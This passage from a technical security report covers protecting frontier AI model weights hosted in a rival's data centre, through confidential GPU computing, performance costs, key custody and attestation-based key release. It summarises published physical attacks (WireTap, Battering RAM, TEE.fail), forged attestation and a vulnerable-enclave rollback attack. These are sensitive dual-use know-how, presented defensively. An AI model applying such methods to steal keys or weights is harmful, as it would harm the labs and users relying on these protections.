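The GB200, one of the chips at Colossus, is missing from that list. A GB200 rack uses the same generation of GPU as the HGX B200 but pairs it with Nvidia's Grace processor instead of one from Intel or AMD. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and don't mention Grace. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server manufacturer Supermicro, groups the similar GB300 rack with products that support confidential virtual machines. Nvidia's technical documents are better evidence than a marketing page, so a lab should assume that Grace racks lack this support until Nvidia confirms otherwise in writing. If they do lack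 it, some of the newer chips at Colossus protect running weights less well than the older H100s could.

The H100s and H200s also need checking. They support confidential computing only if the server's main processor does, and someone has installed suitable firmware and turned the feature on. Whoever ordered the servers chose the processor, perhaps years before the lab arrived.

Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, fixes the problem with Grace. Its Vera processor has its own confidential computing, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole rack as a single security domain. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists SpaceXAI, CoreWeave, Nebius and Microsoft Azure among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.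 A provider that has adopted the feature may not have turned it on for a particular tenant, especially on older chips.

Most of Nvidia's documents assume a virtual machine, but frontier labs often rent whole servers. A lab with whole servers can install its own hypervisor and run confidential virtual machines on top, but this takes extra work. Jiemian News (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal for developers of frontier models who use dedicated servers at outside clouds and neoclouds. That is almost exactly the position of a lab in a rival's data centre. The product is very new, so a lab should ask which chips and server models it covers. According to Nvidia, Google Cloud, for example, offers confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs, but its Vera Rubin machines are bare metal.

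Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing in October 2025, according to a Google representative whom Jang cites from an industry workshop. The representative said that more customer demand might put it on the schedule. The seventh-generation TPU does check its own firmware when it starts. In May 2024, Google DeepMind had already named TPUs with confidential computing as part of its highest security level.

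Jang found no equivalent of Nvidia's confidential mode for Amazon's Trainium. AWS can attest that the right software is running before the weights are decrypted, but this attestation and AWS's promise about staff access both depend on hardware and signatures that Amazon controls.

Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip, two of which apparently lack a confidential mode. Even with every available protection turned on at Colossus, the copies of the weights in Google's and Amazon's data centres would still depend mainly on those companies' own controls.

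### Closed memory and encrypted memory

Descriptions of whether GPU memory is encrypted are inconsistent, even within a single paper. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states in its introduction that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but its detailed list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the link to the processor, the command channel and the traffic between GPUs.

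The detailed list is more likely to be right. On Hopper, the GPU divides its memory into a protected and an unprotected region. Hardware firewalls stop the CPU and neighbouring GPUs from reading the protected region. Data inside that region is unencrypted so that the GPU can work at full speed. Jang also describes the H100's memory as protected by access control rather than encryption. Nvidia's description of Blackwell does not suggest that this has changed.

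Nvidia says Vera Rubin "protects" memory, which may or may not mean that the data there is encrypted. VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every bus, but a bus is a connection between components, so this doesn't show how data is stored once it arrives.

Whether memory is encrypted or only closed to outside access hardly matters against a host's administrator, because software that tries to read closed memory gets nothing useful. It matters against someone with tools and physical access to the chip. Intel and AMD encrypt the main processor's memory because it is on separate modules connected by exposed wiring. A data-centre GPU's main memory is inside the same sealed package as the chip, which makes it much harder to tap but doesn't encrypt its contents.

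Jang notes that an H100 in confidential mode also leaves some command details and synchronisation data unencrypted, and that the timing of memory transfers could reveal information. These leaks are unlikely to expose terabytes of weights, but they might help a competitor work out the model's architecture.

### What it costs in speed

Labs are short of computing capacity, so whether they use confidential mode depends partly on how much capacity it takes up. Two sets of tests from 2026 produced very different figures.

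*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a single H100 that Mozilla rented from Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, used a server with eight B200s and an Intel processor with TDX. Both teams compared confidential and normal runs on the same type of machine. In the table, a token is a fragment of text, and every loss is relative to the normal speed. Wang and colleagues report larger throughput gaps than the table does, 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, because they divide by the slower, confidential speed.

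| Model | Hardware and load | Throughput lost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | One H100, 10 requests a second | 15.0% | First token 21.8%, whole request 21.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100, 5 requests a second | 17.5% | First token 27.8%, whole request 27.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200, 64 requests at once | 38.9% | First token 58%, each later token 51% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | One B200, 64 requests at once | 1.7% | First token 2.3%, each later token 1.7% |
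| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | One B200, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% | Not reported |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Eight B200s, 32 requests at once | About 3% | Not reported |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Four B200s, 32 requests at once | 1.5% | Not reported |

On the H100, the larger model, Qwen3, also reached its limit sooner in confidential mode. Its throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests and 0.84 requests a second, compared with about 40 simultaneous requests and 1.01 a second in normal mode. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity on similar machines. They didn't measure which operations caused the slowdown, and they ran the tests with Secure Boot off, so a lab shouldn't copy their setup.

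#### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid did trace the delays on Blackwell, and found that the GPU calculates as fast as before. The losses come from communication.

Part of the loss comes from the processor's commands to the GPU. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it has to pass through an encrypted channel. In one test with Qwen3.5-9B, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation. That should add about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5, and the measured increase was 2.28. The lab can avoid most of this delay by using CUDA graphs, which bundle many commands into one.

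A related delay explains the poor result for Qwen3-8B. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. Nemotron's design doesn't allow this overlap, so the delay affects it little. Moving the copy to a separate worker program restores the overlap, and with this and a few other changes the performance loss on a single GPU fell below 1%. Standard versions of the popular serving programs didn't yet include the change.

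Encrypting traffic between GPUs takes 10% to 18% of the links' capacity, and better software can't remove this overhead. How much it slows the service depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. MiniMax-M2.7 slowed about half as much on four GPUs as on eight, while still producing 94% as many tokens. Short answers increase the slowdown because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt. With answers of only 256 tokens, the slowdown rose to 14%.

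Loading the weights is much slower, at about 3.5 gigabytes a second for each GPU instead of 51.6. Filling a GPU with 125 gigabytes of weights would take 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks, but a lab that often swaps models would notice it.

#### Scaling up to a frontier model

The Blackwell results are more relevant to a frontier lab, which writes or adapts its own serving software and can make these changes. Nvidia also claims up to 98% of normal performance. Nvidia and the company Confidential.ai both have reasons to want the losses to be small, but Asad and Grunseid published their bad results alongside the good ones and explained the difference. The same software problems may partly explain the H100 losses, but separating their effect from the limits of the older chip would require measurements inside the system.

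Neither set of tests covers a model that spans several servers. Servers normally send data straight from one GPU's memory to another's over the network, but confidential mode blocks this on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested. The data has to go through both servers' main processors instead, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much time that takes. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least two H100 servers, so the detour could slow it considerably. A server with eight B200s has nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable GPU memory, enough to hold such a model. Operators of larger models, or of services that split the work between groups of servers, would have to wait for TDISP or use a whole Vera Rubin rack.

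Training costs more, at roughly 10% to 13% on eight B200s in the better configurations, because the GPUs exchange data constantly.

Even a small loss of throughput is expensive at the scale of Anthropic's lease. If SpaceX's full capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month and all of it goes to serving the model, losing 3% of throughput wastes about $93 million a month, and losing 15% wastes $465 million. A lab with more demand than its chips can serve would also lose sales. Confidential mode also disables the usual tools for examining what the GPU is doing, which makes the causes of poor performance harder to find.

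### Why other kinds of encryption can't replace it yet

Confidential computing requires the lab to trust Nvidia and either Intel or AMD. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this, because the chips would never hold decrypted weights. But calculating with encrypted numbers takes far more work than calculating with ordinary ones. Schemes for language models usually have to change the model as well, because homomorphic encryption handles addition and multiplication much better than the other functions models use. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) say in *SpliTEE* that existing schemes do part of the calculation without encryption.

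Another approach splits the work. A small protected machine handles the secret data, and a fast, unprotected GPU does the heavy multiplication on a disguised version of it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, built a system of this kind called Talaria. Let E be the numbers derived from a user's prompt and W a block of the model's weights, so that the model needs the product EW. Talaria works as follows:

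1. During setup, the user's confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a matrix P that doesn't need to be secret. The GPU returns PW.
2. For each new token, the virtual machine picks a secret random matrix S and calculates a mask, M = SP.
3. It sends the GPU only the masked numbers, E + M. The GPU returns (E + M)W, which equals EW + MW.
4. The virtual machine calculates MW as S(PW), using the answer from setup, and subtracts it. This leaves EW.

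The GPU never receives E, and the virtual machine never receives W. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the masks didn't change the model's answers, and they reduced the share of tokens that the best attacks could reconstruct from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%.

Talaria keeps the weights, W, in the memory of an unprotected GPU throughout, so the host can read them. Huang and colleagues want to protect users from the company running the GPUs, which they assume also owns the model. They also assume that this company is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the procedure but studies everything it sees. A lab renting from a rival instead needs to protect its model from the company running the GPUs.

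Talaria still needs trusted hardware to protect the weights from users. The virtual machine has access to both E and EW, and anyone who collected enough of these pairs could solve for W with ordinary algebra. The scheme therefore depends on attestation to ensure that the virtual machine runs only approved code.

SpliTEE divides the work in a similar way and also protects only prompts, which it hides with calibrated random noise. It is nearly twice as fast as running the whole model on a processor with TDX. Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested it on models with three and four billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the largest.

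A few split schemes do try to hide the weights. SOTER, designed for models on users' own devices, multiplies the parameters of some operations by a secret random number before giving them to the GPU. If a whole block of weights is multiplied by the same number, the GPU's owner still learns the ratios between them, which is most of what a competitor would want. TwinShield tries to protect both weights and prompts in a cloud, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues consider part of its masking method open to algebraic attack and note that it has no security proof. TwinShield also has to round the model's numbers, which makes the answers less accurate.

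## Holding the keys and releasing them to the right machine

Confidential computing gives the lab a protected place to decrypt its weights, but someone still has to hold the decryption key and decide which machines may use it. If the host can do both, its executives can have someone decrypt a stored copy of the weights without attacking a running server.

### Envelope encryption

A key service can't practically encrypt a whole model itself. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives a limit of 64 kibibytes for each request, so a model of two terabytes would take about 30 million requests. The usual solution is to use two keys:

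1. The lab generates a random data key on its own machine and encrypts the weight files with it.
2. It sends the data key to the key service, which encrypts it with a second key, the key-encryption key. Engineers call this wrapping. The key-encryption key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM).
3. The lab stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted files and erases the unwrapped one.

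The host stores the weights encrypted with a data key, and the data key encrypted with a key-encryption key held in a hardware security module (HSM). Decrypting the weights requires the data key, which only the HSM can decrypt. The lab can therefore protect terabytes of weights by controlling the 32-byte key-encryption key, and can log every use of it.

The HSM stops people from copying K, but it will use K for any request that satisfies its rules. A thief who can get one request approved doesn't need K itself. Security therefore depends on who writes those rules and who enforces them.

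A model's size also complicates encryption. Google Cloud recommends the AES-GCM cipher, which can safely encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so a lab has to split two terabytes of weights into at least 30 pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a lab can exceed such limits if it encrypts many models with the same key.

### Five ways to hold the key-encryption key

The table runs from the weakest option to the strongest, judged by how well each protects the weights from a rival host.

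| Option | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Host-managed key | Someone who steals a drive | Host staff who can read the lab's storage; the host's management |
| Customer-managed key in the host's key service | Also most individual employees of the host | The host's management; an intruder in the lab's cloud account |
| Imported key | The same people, and the host once it has really deleted its copy | The host's management while the key is loaded |
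| Key in an outside HSM | A host that tries to decrypt stored weights without asking | A host that gets a request approved and keeps the data key |
| Key that the lab's own service releases only to attested machines | The host's administrators and management, unless they defeat the trusted execution environment (TEE) | Physical attackers; forged attestation; flaws in approved software; anyone who can edit the release policy |

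#### A host-managed key

Cloud providers encrypt stored data by default with keys they create and manage. On Google Cloud, customers can't control these keys, and several customers' data typically shares a key-encryption key, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*. Default encryption protects the data on a stolen drive, but it doesn't stop an employee with permission to read the lab's storage from reading the weights, because the storage service decrypts files automatically for anyone with that permission.

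#### A customer-managed key in the host's key service

Here the lab creates the key, chooses which accounts may use it, sees a log of its use and can disable it. AWS designed its service so that nobody, including its own employees, can retrieve a customer's unencrypted keys or use them without permission. Google Cloud likewise gives its employees no access to unencrypted customer keys. These restrictions are serious obstacles for a technician or a single dishonest administrator.

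Although the lab sets the policy for "customer-managed" keys, the host enforces it. The host owns the HSMs, and it writes and runs the software that checks each request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the host "essentially has access" to such a key service and could bypass the policy to decrypt the weights.

A host's staff may also have permission to use the key. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* lists reasons an employee might start an operation that uses a customer's key, including making backups, answering support requests, fixing faults and checking that the customer is obeying the terms of service. Some customers can have Google attach a reason code to every request to use their key, and can refuse requests based on that code.

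This is useful against careless access, but it covers only the moment when data passes from storage into use, and some virtual-machine and disk features are exempt. Refusing Google's automatic system operations makes the customer's service unavailable, according to Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*. Google's systems also generate the justification codes, so a lab that distrusts Google's management can't rely on them.

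The lab's own cloud account is another weak point. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the account of a lab's AWS administrator, finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt them.

#### An imported key

The lab can generate K in its own HSM and load a copy into the host's key service. While the copy is there, it is protected no better than any other customer-managed key, but the lab can delete it on demand or give it an expiry date. AWS's *External key stores* suggests that a very short expiry might give the lab about as much control as an outside HSM would, without the same risk of delays and outages. The lab would import the key just before a planned start and let it expire soon afterwards.

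The lab still has to trust the host to delete every copy of a key. Key services keep backups so that customers don't lose their data. Google Cloud, for example, takes hourly snapshots of its key database and keeps them for four days. It also copies a full backup to archival storage every day. Google encrypts the backups, but it also holds the keys to them.

#### A key in an outside HSM

With an external key store, K stays in an HSM that the lab runs outside AWS. Whenever AWS needs a data key, its key service sends the wrapped key to a proxy, a small program that the lab runs. The proxy passes the request to the HSM or refuses it. AWS also adds its own layer of encryption, so neither company can unwrap the data key alone. Google Cloud sells a similar service called Cloud External Key Manager.

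AWS discourages most customers from using external key stores because of the cost and the risk of outages, and says that custom key stores "are not more secure than the standard key store". That advice is reasonable for a customer who trusts AWS and worries about outsiders, but it doesn't fit a lab that worries about its host. If the lab keeps its keys in an outside HSM, the host can't decrypt stored weights in secret, because every request goes through the lab's proxy and appears in its log.

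An outside HSM protects the key much less after the lab approves a request. AWS removes its own encryption layer and passes the data key to whichever of its services asked for it. The lab has to trust AWS to report accurately what the key is for and not to keep the key.

#### A key released only to an attested machine

In the strongest option, the key service releases the data key only to a machine whose attestation matches the lab's approved list, and encrypts the key so that only that machine can read it.

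AWS first offered measurement-based key release for its isolated enclaves. In September 2025, it extended this to whole virtual machines and servers, including those with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). The lab builds a machine image, records its measurements and writes them into the key's policy. Google Cloud's Confidential Space and Azure's Secure Key Release serve the same purpose.

When the lab uses AWS's key service, Amazon signs the attestation, checks it and releases the key. This stops a rogue administrator at either company but still requires the lab to trust Amazon's management. An outside HSM without attestation prevents Amazon's management from using K in secret but can't check which machine will end up with the data key. A lab with a rival host needs both protections, so it should run its own attestation-checking key service outside the host's control, preferably on machines whose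 attestation comes from the chipmakers.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such a service is difficult to build because it has to protect its keys, validate attestations correctly and communicate securely over an outside network. They also describe a key service inside the TEE, which is effectively what RAND requires at SL4 and SL5. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so one of them might have to run continuously to keep the key in its encrypted memory.

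### Keys for weights and keys for clients' data

The "customer" who manages a key in a cloud provider's product description is often a client of the lab. For example, a bank that uses Claude through a cloud might hold a key that protects its stored prompts. If the bank disabled that key, it would lose access to its own data, but the weights would be unaffected. The bank's key also doesn't show that the lab controls any key of its own.

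Cohere, which trains language models for businesses, documents a clear example. Its Model Vault Encrypted service protects clients' prompts from Cohere, which runs the infrastructure. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes how:

1. Each confidential virtual machine generates a pair of keys when it starts. The private key stays in protected memory, and the machine includes the public key in its attestation.
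2. The client's software checks the attestation and encrypts each request with the public key.
3. The machine decrypts the request inside the TEE and encrypts the answer before sending it back.
4. Machines share their private keys only with other machines that have passed attestation, so that any of them can answer a client.

Cohere's client keys are created inside the TEE and never leave it. They can disappear when the machines shut down, because each request is short. A weight key has to outlast any particular machine because the lab will load the same files many times, so it usually starts with the lab and then enters the TEE.

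The client still has to trust the chipmakers and Intel's attestation service. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that the operator can also see the timing and size of requests and can stop the machines. It covers clients' data, not the custody of Cohere's own weights.

### Loading a two-terabyte model

No published standard appears to cover the custody of model weights. A report by NIST, the American standards agency, on confidential computing and key protection concentrates on the data AI systems process. RAND's conditions for SL4 specify what the system must achieve but not how to build it. Nvidia's reference design comes closest to a working procedure.

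Nvidia wrote that design for a business that runs a model provider's software on its own servers or a contractor's. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* therefore puts the key service "on-prem", meaning on the site where the model runs. In a rival's data centre, that would give the host physical access to the HSM, so the lab should keep the key service elsewhere. The rest of the design suits a lab well because it gives one party authority over key release and another control of the servers, and by default the party releasing keys can't administer the servers.

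Suppose a model has two trillion parameters at one byte each, which makes 2 terabytes. The lab wants to run it on a Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs, because Nvidia offers confidential computing across that whole rack. It splits the weights into 72 files, one for each GPU, and gives each file its own data key. Each file is about 27.8 gigabytes, small enough to encrypt in one operation. Suppose also that the rack runs 18 confidential virtual machines with four GPUs each. Loading the model then takes eight steps:

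1. The lab builds and signs an image for the virtual machines, containing the loader and the serving software. It records the image's measurements and writes them into the release policy.
2. The lab encrypts the 72 files, and its HSM wraps the 72 data keys with K. The lab uploads the files and the wrapped keys to the host's storage, where the host can copy them but not read them.
3. The host starts the 18 virtual machines from the lab's image, with the GPUs in confidential mode.
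4. The lab's verifier asks each machine for a fresh attestation. The machine includes a temporary public key in its signed reply.
5. The verifier refuses the machine if the attestation is old, the firmware or software is unexpected, a security feature is off or the manufacturer has revoked a certificate.
6. Each approved machine sends its four wrapped data keys to the key service. The HSM unwraps them, and the service encrypts them with the machine's temporary public key before sending them back. The reply crosses the host's network, but the host can't read it.
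7. The machine recovers the data keys, decrypts its four files in protected memory and sends the weights over the encrypted links to its GPUs, which hold them decrypted.
8. The machines erase the data keys and any leftover copies from the main processors' memory, then start answering requests.

At the loading speed Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s in confidential mode, each GPU would receive its share of the weights in about eight seconds, if the storage could keep up.

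The 72 data keys total only 2,304 bytes, and anyone who obtained them and the encrypted files would have the whole model. A limit on outgoing data that would make the theft of 2 terabytes take weeks wouldn't noticeably delay the theft of the keys, so the lab has to watch for tiny leaks as well as large transfers.

The published test of this design was much smaller than a full rack. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that ran on servers with RTX PRO 6000 cards and AMD processors, with attestation software and a key service from the security company Fortanix. A lab would have to test key release at rack scale itself.

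### Revoking the key

Suppose the lab later falls out with the host and disables K. The effect depends on where each copy of the weights is:

| Item | After the lab disables K |
|---|---|
| Encrypted files in the host's storage | Unreadable, unless someone has kept the data keys |
| A rack that is about to load the model | The key service refuses, and the load fails |
| A rack that is already running the model | It keeps answering requests |
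| The same rack after a restart | It has lost the weights and can't load them again |
| A data key that someone copied earlier | It still decrypts its file |

A running rack doesn't need K, because its GPUs already hold the decrypted weights. It also doesn't normally have to repeat attestation, which Nvidia describes as typically a one-time event at startup.

Cloud disks behave the same way. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that a server keeps the data key in its Nitro hardware while an encrypted disk is attached. If the customer disables the key-encryption key, the server can still read and write to the disk. When the customer detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware, and the next attempt to attach the disk fails.

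To finish the revocation, the lab has to stop its software on all 18 machines and overwrite the GPUs' memory, or have the power cut. Normally it can do this remotely within seconds. If the host has blocked the lab's connection, the weights could stay in memory indefinitely. The TEE should still prevent the host from reading them, but the host would have unlimited time to try a physical attack.

A lab can limit this risk by building an expiry time into the loader. The loader asks the key service for a new permit every r hours, and each permit lasts T hours. If the permit expires, the loader erases the weights. A revoked copy can therefore run for at most T hours, and an authorised copy keeps running through any key-service outage shorter than T − r hours. With hourly requests and 12-hour permits, for example, a revoked copy could run for up to 12 hours, and an outage of less than 11 hours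 would not interrupt an authorised one. The loader needs a clock that the host can't turn back. A thief who has frozen or copied the memory can still ignore the expiry time.

### Rotating keys

Rotation means replacing a key with a new one, either on a schedule or after a suspected leak. When a Google Cloud customer rotates the key for a storage bucket, existing files stay encrypted under the old version, and the service uses the new version only for new files. A lab that has rotated K but not re-encrypted its weight files may therefore still depend on the old key.

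The lab can bring existing files under the new key by unwrapping the 72 data keys and wrapping them again with the new K, which takes moments because the weight files don't change. Alternatively, it can generate new data keys and encrypt all 2 terabytes again.

The quick method is enough for routine rotation, but it may not be enough after a leak. A thief with the old K and the old wrapped keys can recover the data keys, and those keys still open the files if the lab has only rewrapped them. The lab therefore has to encrypt the files again with new data keys and delete the old copies everywhere. If the thief has already copied the encrypted files, nothing the lab does with its keys will prevent the thief from decrypting them.

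Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. A lab with several hosts should give each host its own K and data keys. Then it can cut off SpaceX, for example, without interrupting the copies at Amazon, and a data key stolen at one host won't open the files at another.

Encrypted files also need protection from copying. An attacker can keep copies for years, hoping to steal the key later or break the encryption with a quantum computer. This matters more for a model with dangerous capabilities, or one whose architecture the lab will keep using, than for one that will soon be obsolete.

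### Who may change the release policy

Anyone who can edit the release policy can decrypt the weights, even if their account has no permission to decrypt them. The lab should require two people to approve any change that widens access, such as adding a measurement to the approved list, naming a new policy administrator or exporting a backup of K. Many HSMs can enforce this by rejecting such commands until a set number of administrators have signed them.

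Requiring two administrators to approve a policy change greatly reduces the risk of a malicious one if their accounts are hard to compromise together. Suppose, for illustration, that five people can change the policy and each has a 1% chance a year of being hacked or bribed. If any one of them can act alone, the yearly chance of a malicious change is about 4.9%. If two must approve it, the chance falls to about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that one compromise doesn't make another more likely, but a single intrusion into the system that manages all their laptops would give an attacker enough accounts to bypass the rule.

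Two-person approval would be impractical for ordinary key releases, because servers restart at all hours and releases have to be approved automatically. Requiring it for an emergency shutdown would also be a mistake, because the lab might lose the model while waiting for a second person, which is worse than losing some revenue by stopping key release unnecessarily. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls instead for a documented authority to order the shutdown, an audit record and a recovery procedure.

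The approval can also involve two organisations. Anthropic has explored letting other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. One way to do this would be to split the data key D into a random string A and a second string B = D ⊕ A, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Each server would hold one string and check the attestation itself, and the machine would calculate A ⊕ B to recover D. Neither string alone reveals anything about D. The drawback is that either server could stop the model from loading.

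#### Signing the loader

The policy also has to identify the software that may receive a key. It can list the exact measurements of each approved version or accept any version that carries the lab's signature. AWS supports measurements of the boot software and of the Secure Boot settings, which determine whose signatures the machine accepts.

Exact measurements are safer but take more work. In the design described in Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, any change to the operating system's core, the drivers or the serving software produces new measurements, which the lab has to approve before it releases production keys. Signatures make updates easier, but the signing key becomes as sensitive as K. Someone who steals it can sign a program that copies out the weights, and the key service will release the data keys to that program.

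A small loader, like the one in Anthropic's sketch, makes exact measurements more practical. It should change rarely, so the lab can list its few approved versions by measurement. For the programs the loader sends to the accelerator, the lab can use signatures. The lab should keep the signing key in an HSM too, and allow only its build server to sign with it.

### When the key service is down

A well-designed system refuses to load the model if the key service fails, as Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires. A fallback that loaded the weights without a check would give an attacker a reason to cause outages.

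The damage from a key service outage depends mainly on how many machines restart while it lasts. If a lab has 1,000 servers and each restarts about once a month, a six-hour outage would keep about eight of them out of service. But if the data centre also loses power during those six hours, all 1,000 will need keys to restart and will stay out of service until the key service recovers.

The lab can reduce the risk by keeping K in several HSMs in different places, with separate network routes to the data centre. AWS warns that customers who lose an external key can never recover their data, so the lab should also keep a copy of the weights under a different key at a site it controls. If it lost K, it would then only have to encrypt and upload the model again.

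Routine maintenance can also cause failures, sometimes long afterwards. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that if a change to a running server's software survives a restart, the measurements will no longer match and the machine will fail attestation. A host that updates firmware across a whole site without telling the lab could prevent every server there from reloading the weights. The two companies need to agree on updates in advance so that the lab can test and approve the new measurements.

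Engineers under pressure to restore the service may want to bypass the check. Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the host restart or replace a virtual machine in an emergency, but doesn't give the host keys or a way to log in. If the repair changes anything the hardware measures, key release resumes only after someone reviews and approves the new measurement.

For its most dangerous models, a lab might keep the key service offline. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. This gives attackers fewer opportunities to request a key, but a server that fails overnight can't recover on its own. This arrangement suits a restricted model on a few racks better than a service with millions of users.

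### Common mistakes

Many of the likely failures leave a readable copy of the weights outside the protected machine, where K no longer matters:

- **Caches.** Loading software may save decrypted weights on a local disk to make the next start faster. Nvidia's design allows readable temporary files only in storage inside the confidential virtual machine, which has to delete them when it shuts down.
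- **Checkpoints.** Training software regularly saves the unfinished model so that it can resume after a crash. A lab that carefully encrypts the final weights may leave nearly identical ones in a training folder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying the unencrypted files once the lab has prepared the encrypted version. The lab should at least move any copy that it needs to a better-protected site.
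- **Backups.** An automatic backup can copy a cache or checkpoint before anyone deletes it. A backup that contains both the wrapped data keys and an exported copy of K is as good as an unencrypted model.

A lab can also leave the release policy too broad. If it creates a key on AWS without writing a policy, AWS supplies a default that gives the lab's account full access, including permission to decrypt. Adding a rule for attested machines doesn't remove that access, so an intruder in the account can still use the key from an unattested machine. The lab also has to delete or narrow the default permission.

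A policy can also keep accepting software that the lab no longer uses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the resulting attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Suppose an old image contains the vLLM flaw that lets users run their own code. The lab fixes the flaw and installs a new image everywhere but leaves the old image's measurements on the approved list. An attacker who controls one server can start the old image, which passes attestation and receives the data keys. The attacker then uses the flaw to take the weights.

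Old firmware is dangerous for the same reason, and a rival host is well placed to reinstall it. The manufacturer's signature on an old version may still be valid, so the policy should set a minimum version for every component. The policy should also refuse any machine in debug mode, which lets an operator inspect a program's memory.

Nvidia recommends keeping the previous measurements so that operators can roll back if an update fails. That conflicts with removing old versions promptly. A reasonable compromise is to keep the measurements on file but out of the active policy, and to require two people to restore them. If the update fixed a security flaw, the lab shouldn't restore the old version at all.

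A lab can find many of these mistakes before it uploads any weights. Nvidia's acceptance tests use a harmless test key and check that an approved machine receives it. They then repeat the request with an unapproved image, altered launch settings, a GPU outside confidential mode and an expired certificate, all of which should fail. The lab should also test an old image and outdated firmware, and repeat all the tests after every change to the verifier or the key service. The refusal tests matter most, because a service that gave the key to every machine would still pass the first test.

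## What physical access still allows, and what limits it

The strongest method of releasing keys still relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which someone who can open the server may be able to defeat. The host's technicians routinely open servers for repairs, so an attack could be mistaken for a repair. If the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 were all in servers of eight, the site would have 27,500 servers. If one in a hundred needed a repair each month, technicians would open about nine a day.

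A remote attacker can only send commands, which the hardware can reject. Someone with physical access to the server can also attach a device to its wiring, disturb its power supply until a chip malfunctions, or cut a chip open. They can practise on an identical second-hand machine, then work on the real one for as long as nobody is watching.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, the design protects against technicians who handle hardware that isn't running, but it relies on whoever houses the running machine not to attack the chips. In a cloud, that company usually runs the hypervisor too, so the customer has to trust it with the hardware while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator. A lab that distrusts a rival host with the hypervisor has little reason to trust it with the hardware.

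### The published attacks

The WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks, all published in 2025, use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way server processors encrypt memory. As long as the key stays the same, identical data at the same address always produces identical encrypted data. An attacker watching the memory traffic can therefore see when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out a secret from the repetitions. An attacker can also make two addresses lead to the same place in memory and reach protected data through the wrong one.

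| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | What it exposed | Chipmakers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory | No figure from Intel; the same group's later equipment cost under $1,000 | Secrets in encrypted memory, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | On Intel, the power to read and change protected memory, and so to attack attestation keys | Intel: out of scope, though a setting on newer processors helps |
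| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |

SGX is an Intel technology that protects a single program. Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, relies on SGX for attestation.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. In 2024 the same team had published BadRAM, an attack that Intel and AMD fixed in software. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), Battering RAM gets past a check for misleading memory addresses that the server makes only at startup. KU Leuven says the people who could carry out the attack include data-centre maintenance staff, and warns that it leaves no trace.

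*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most to a lab because the attack works on recent servers. Earlier work had put the cost of watching memory traffic at around $170,000, which made the threat seem remote, but the researchers did it with second-hand equipment on a hobbyist's budget. The attack requires control of the server's main operating system and physical access to its memory slots, and a host often has both. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.

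They also made a computer pass Nvidia's attestation while it ran GPU work with no protection. They presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer alongside their forged Intel one, so they didn't need to break into the GPU. A lab could be fooled the same way if it checks the processor and the GPU separately without confirming that they belong to the same machine.

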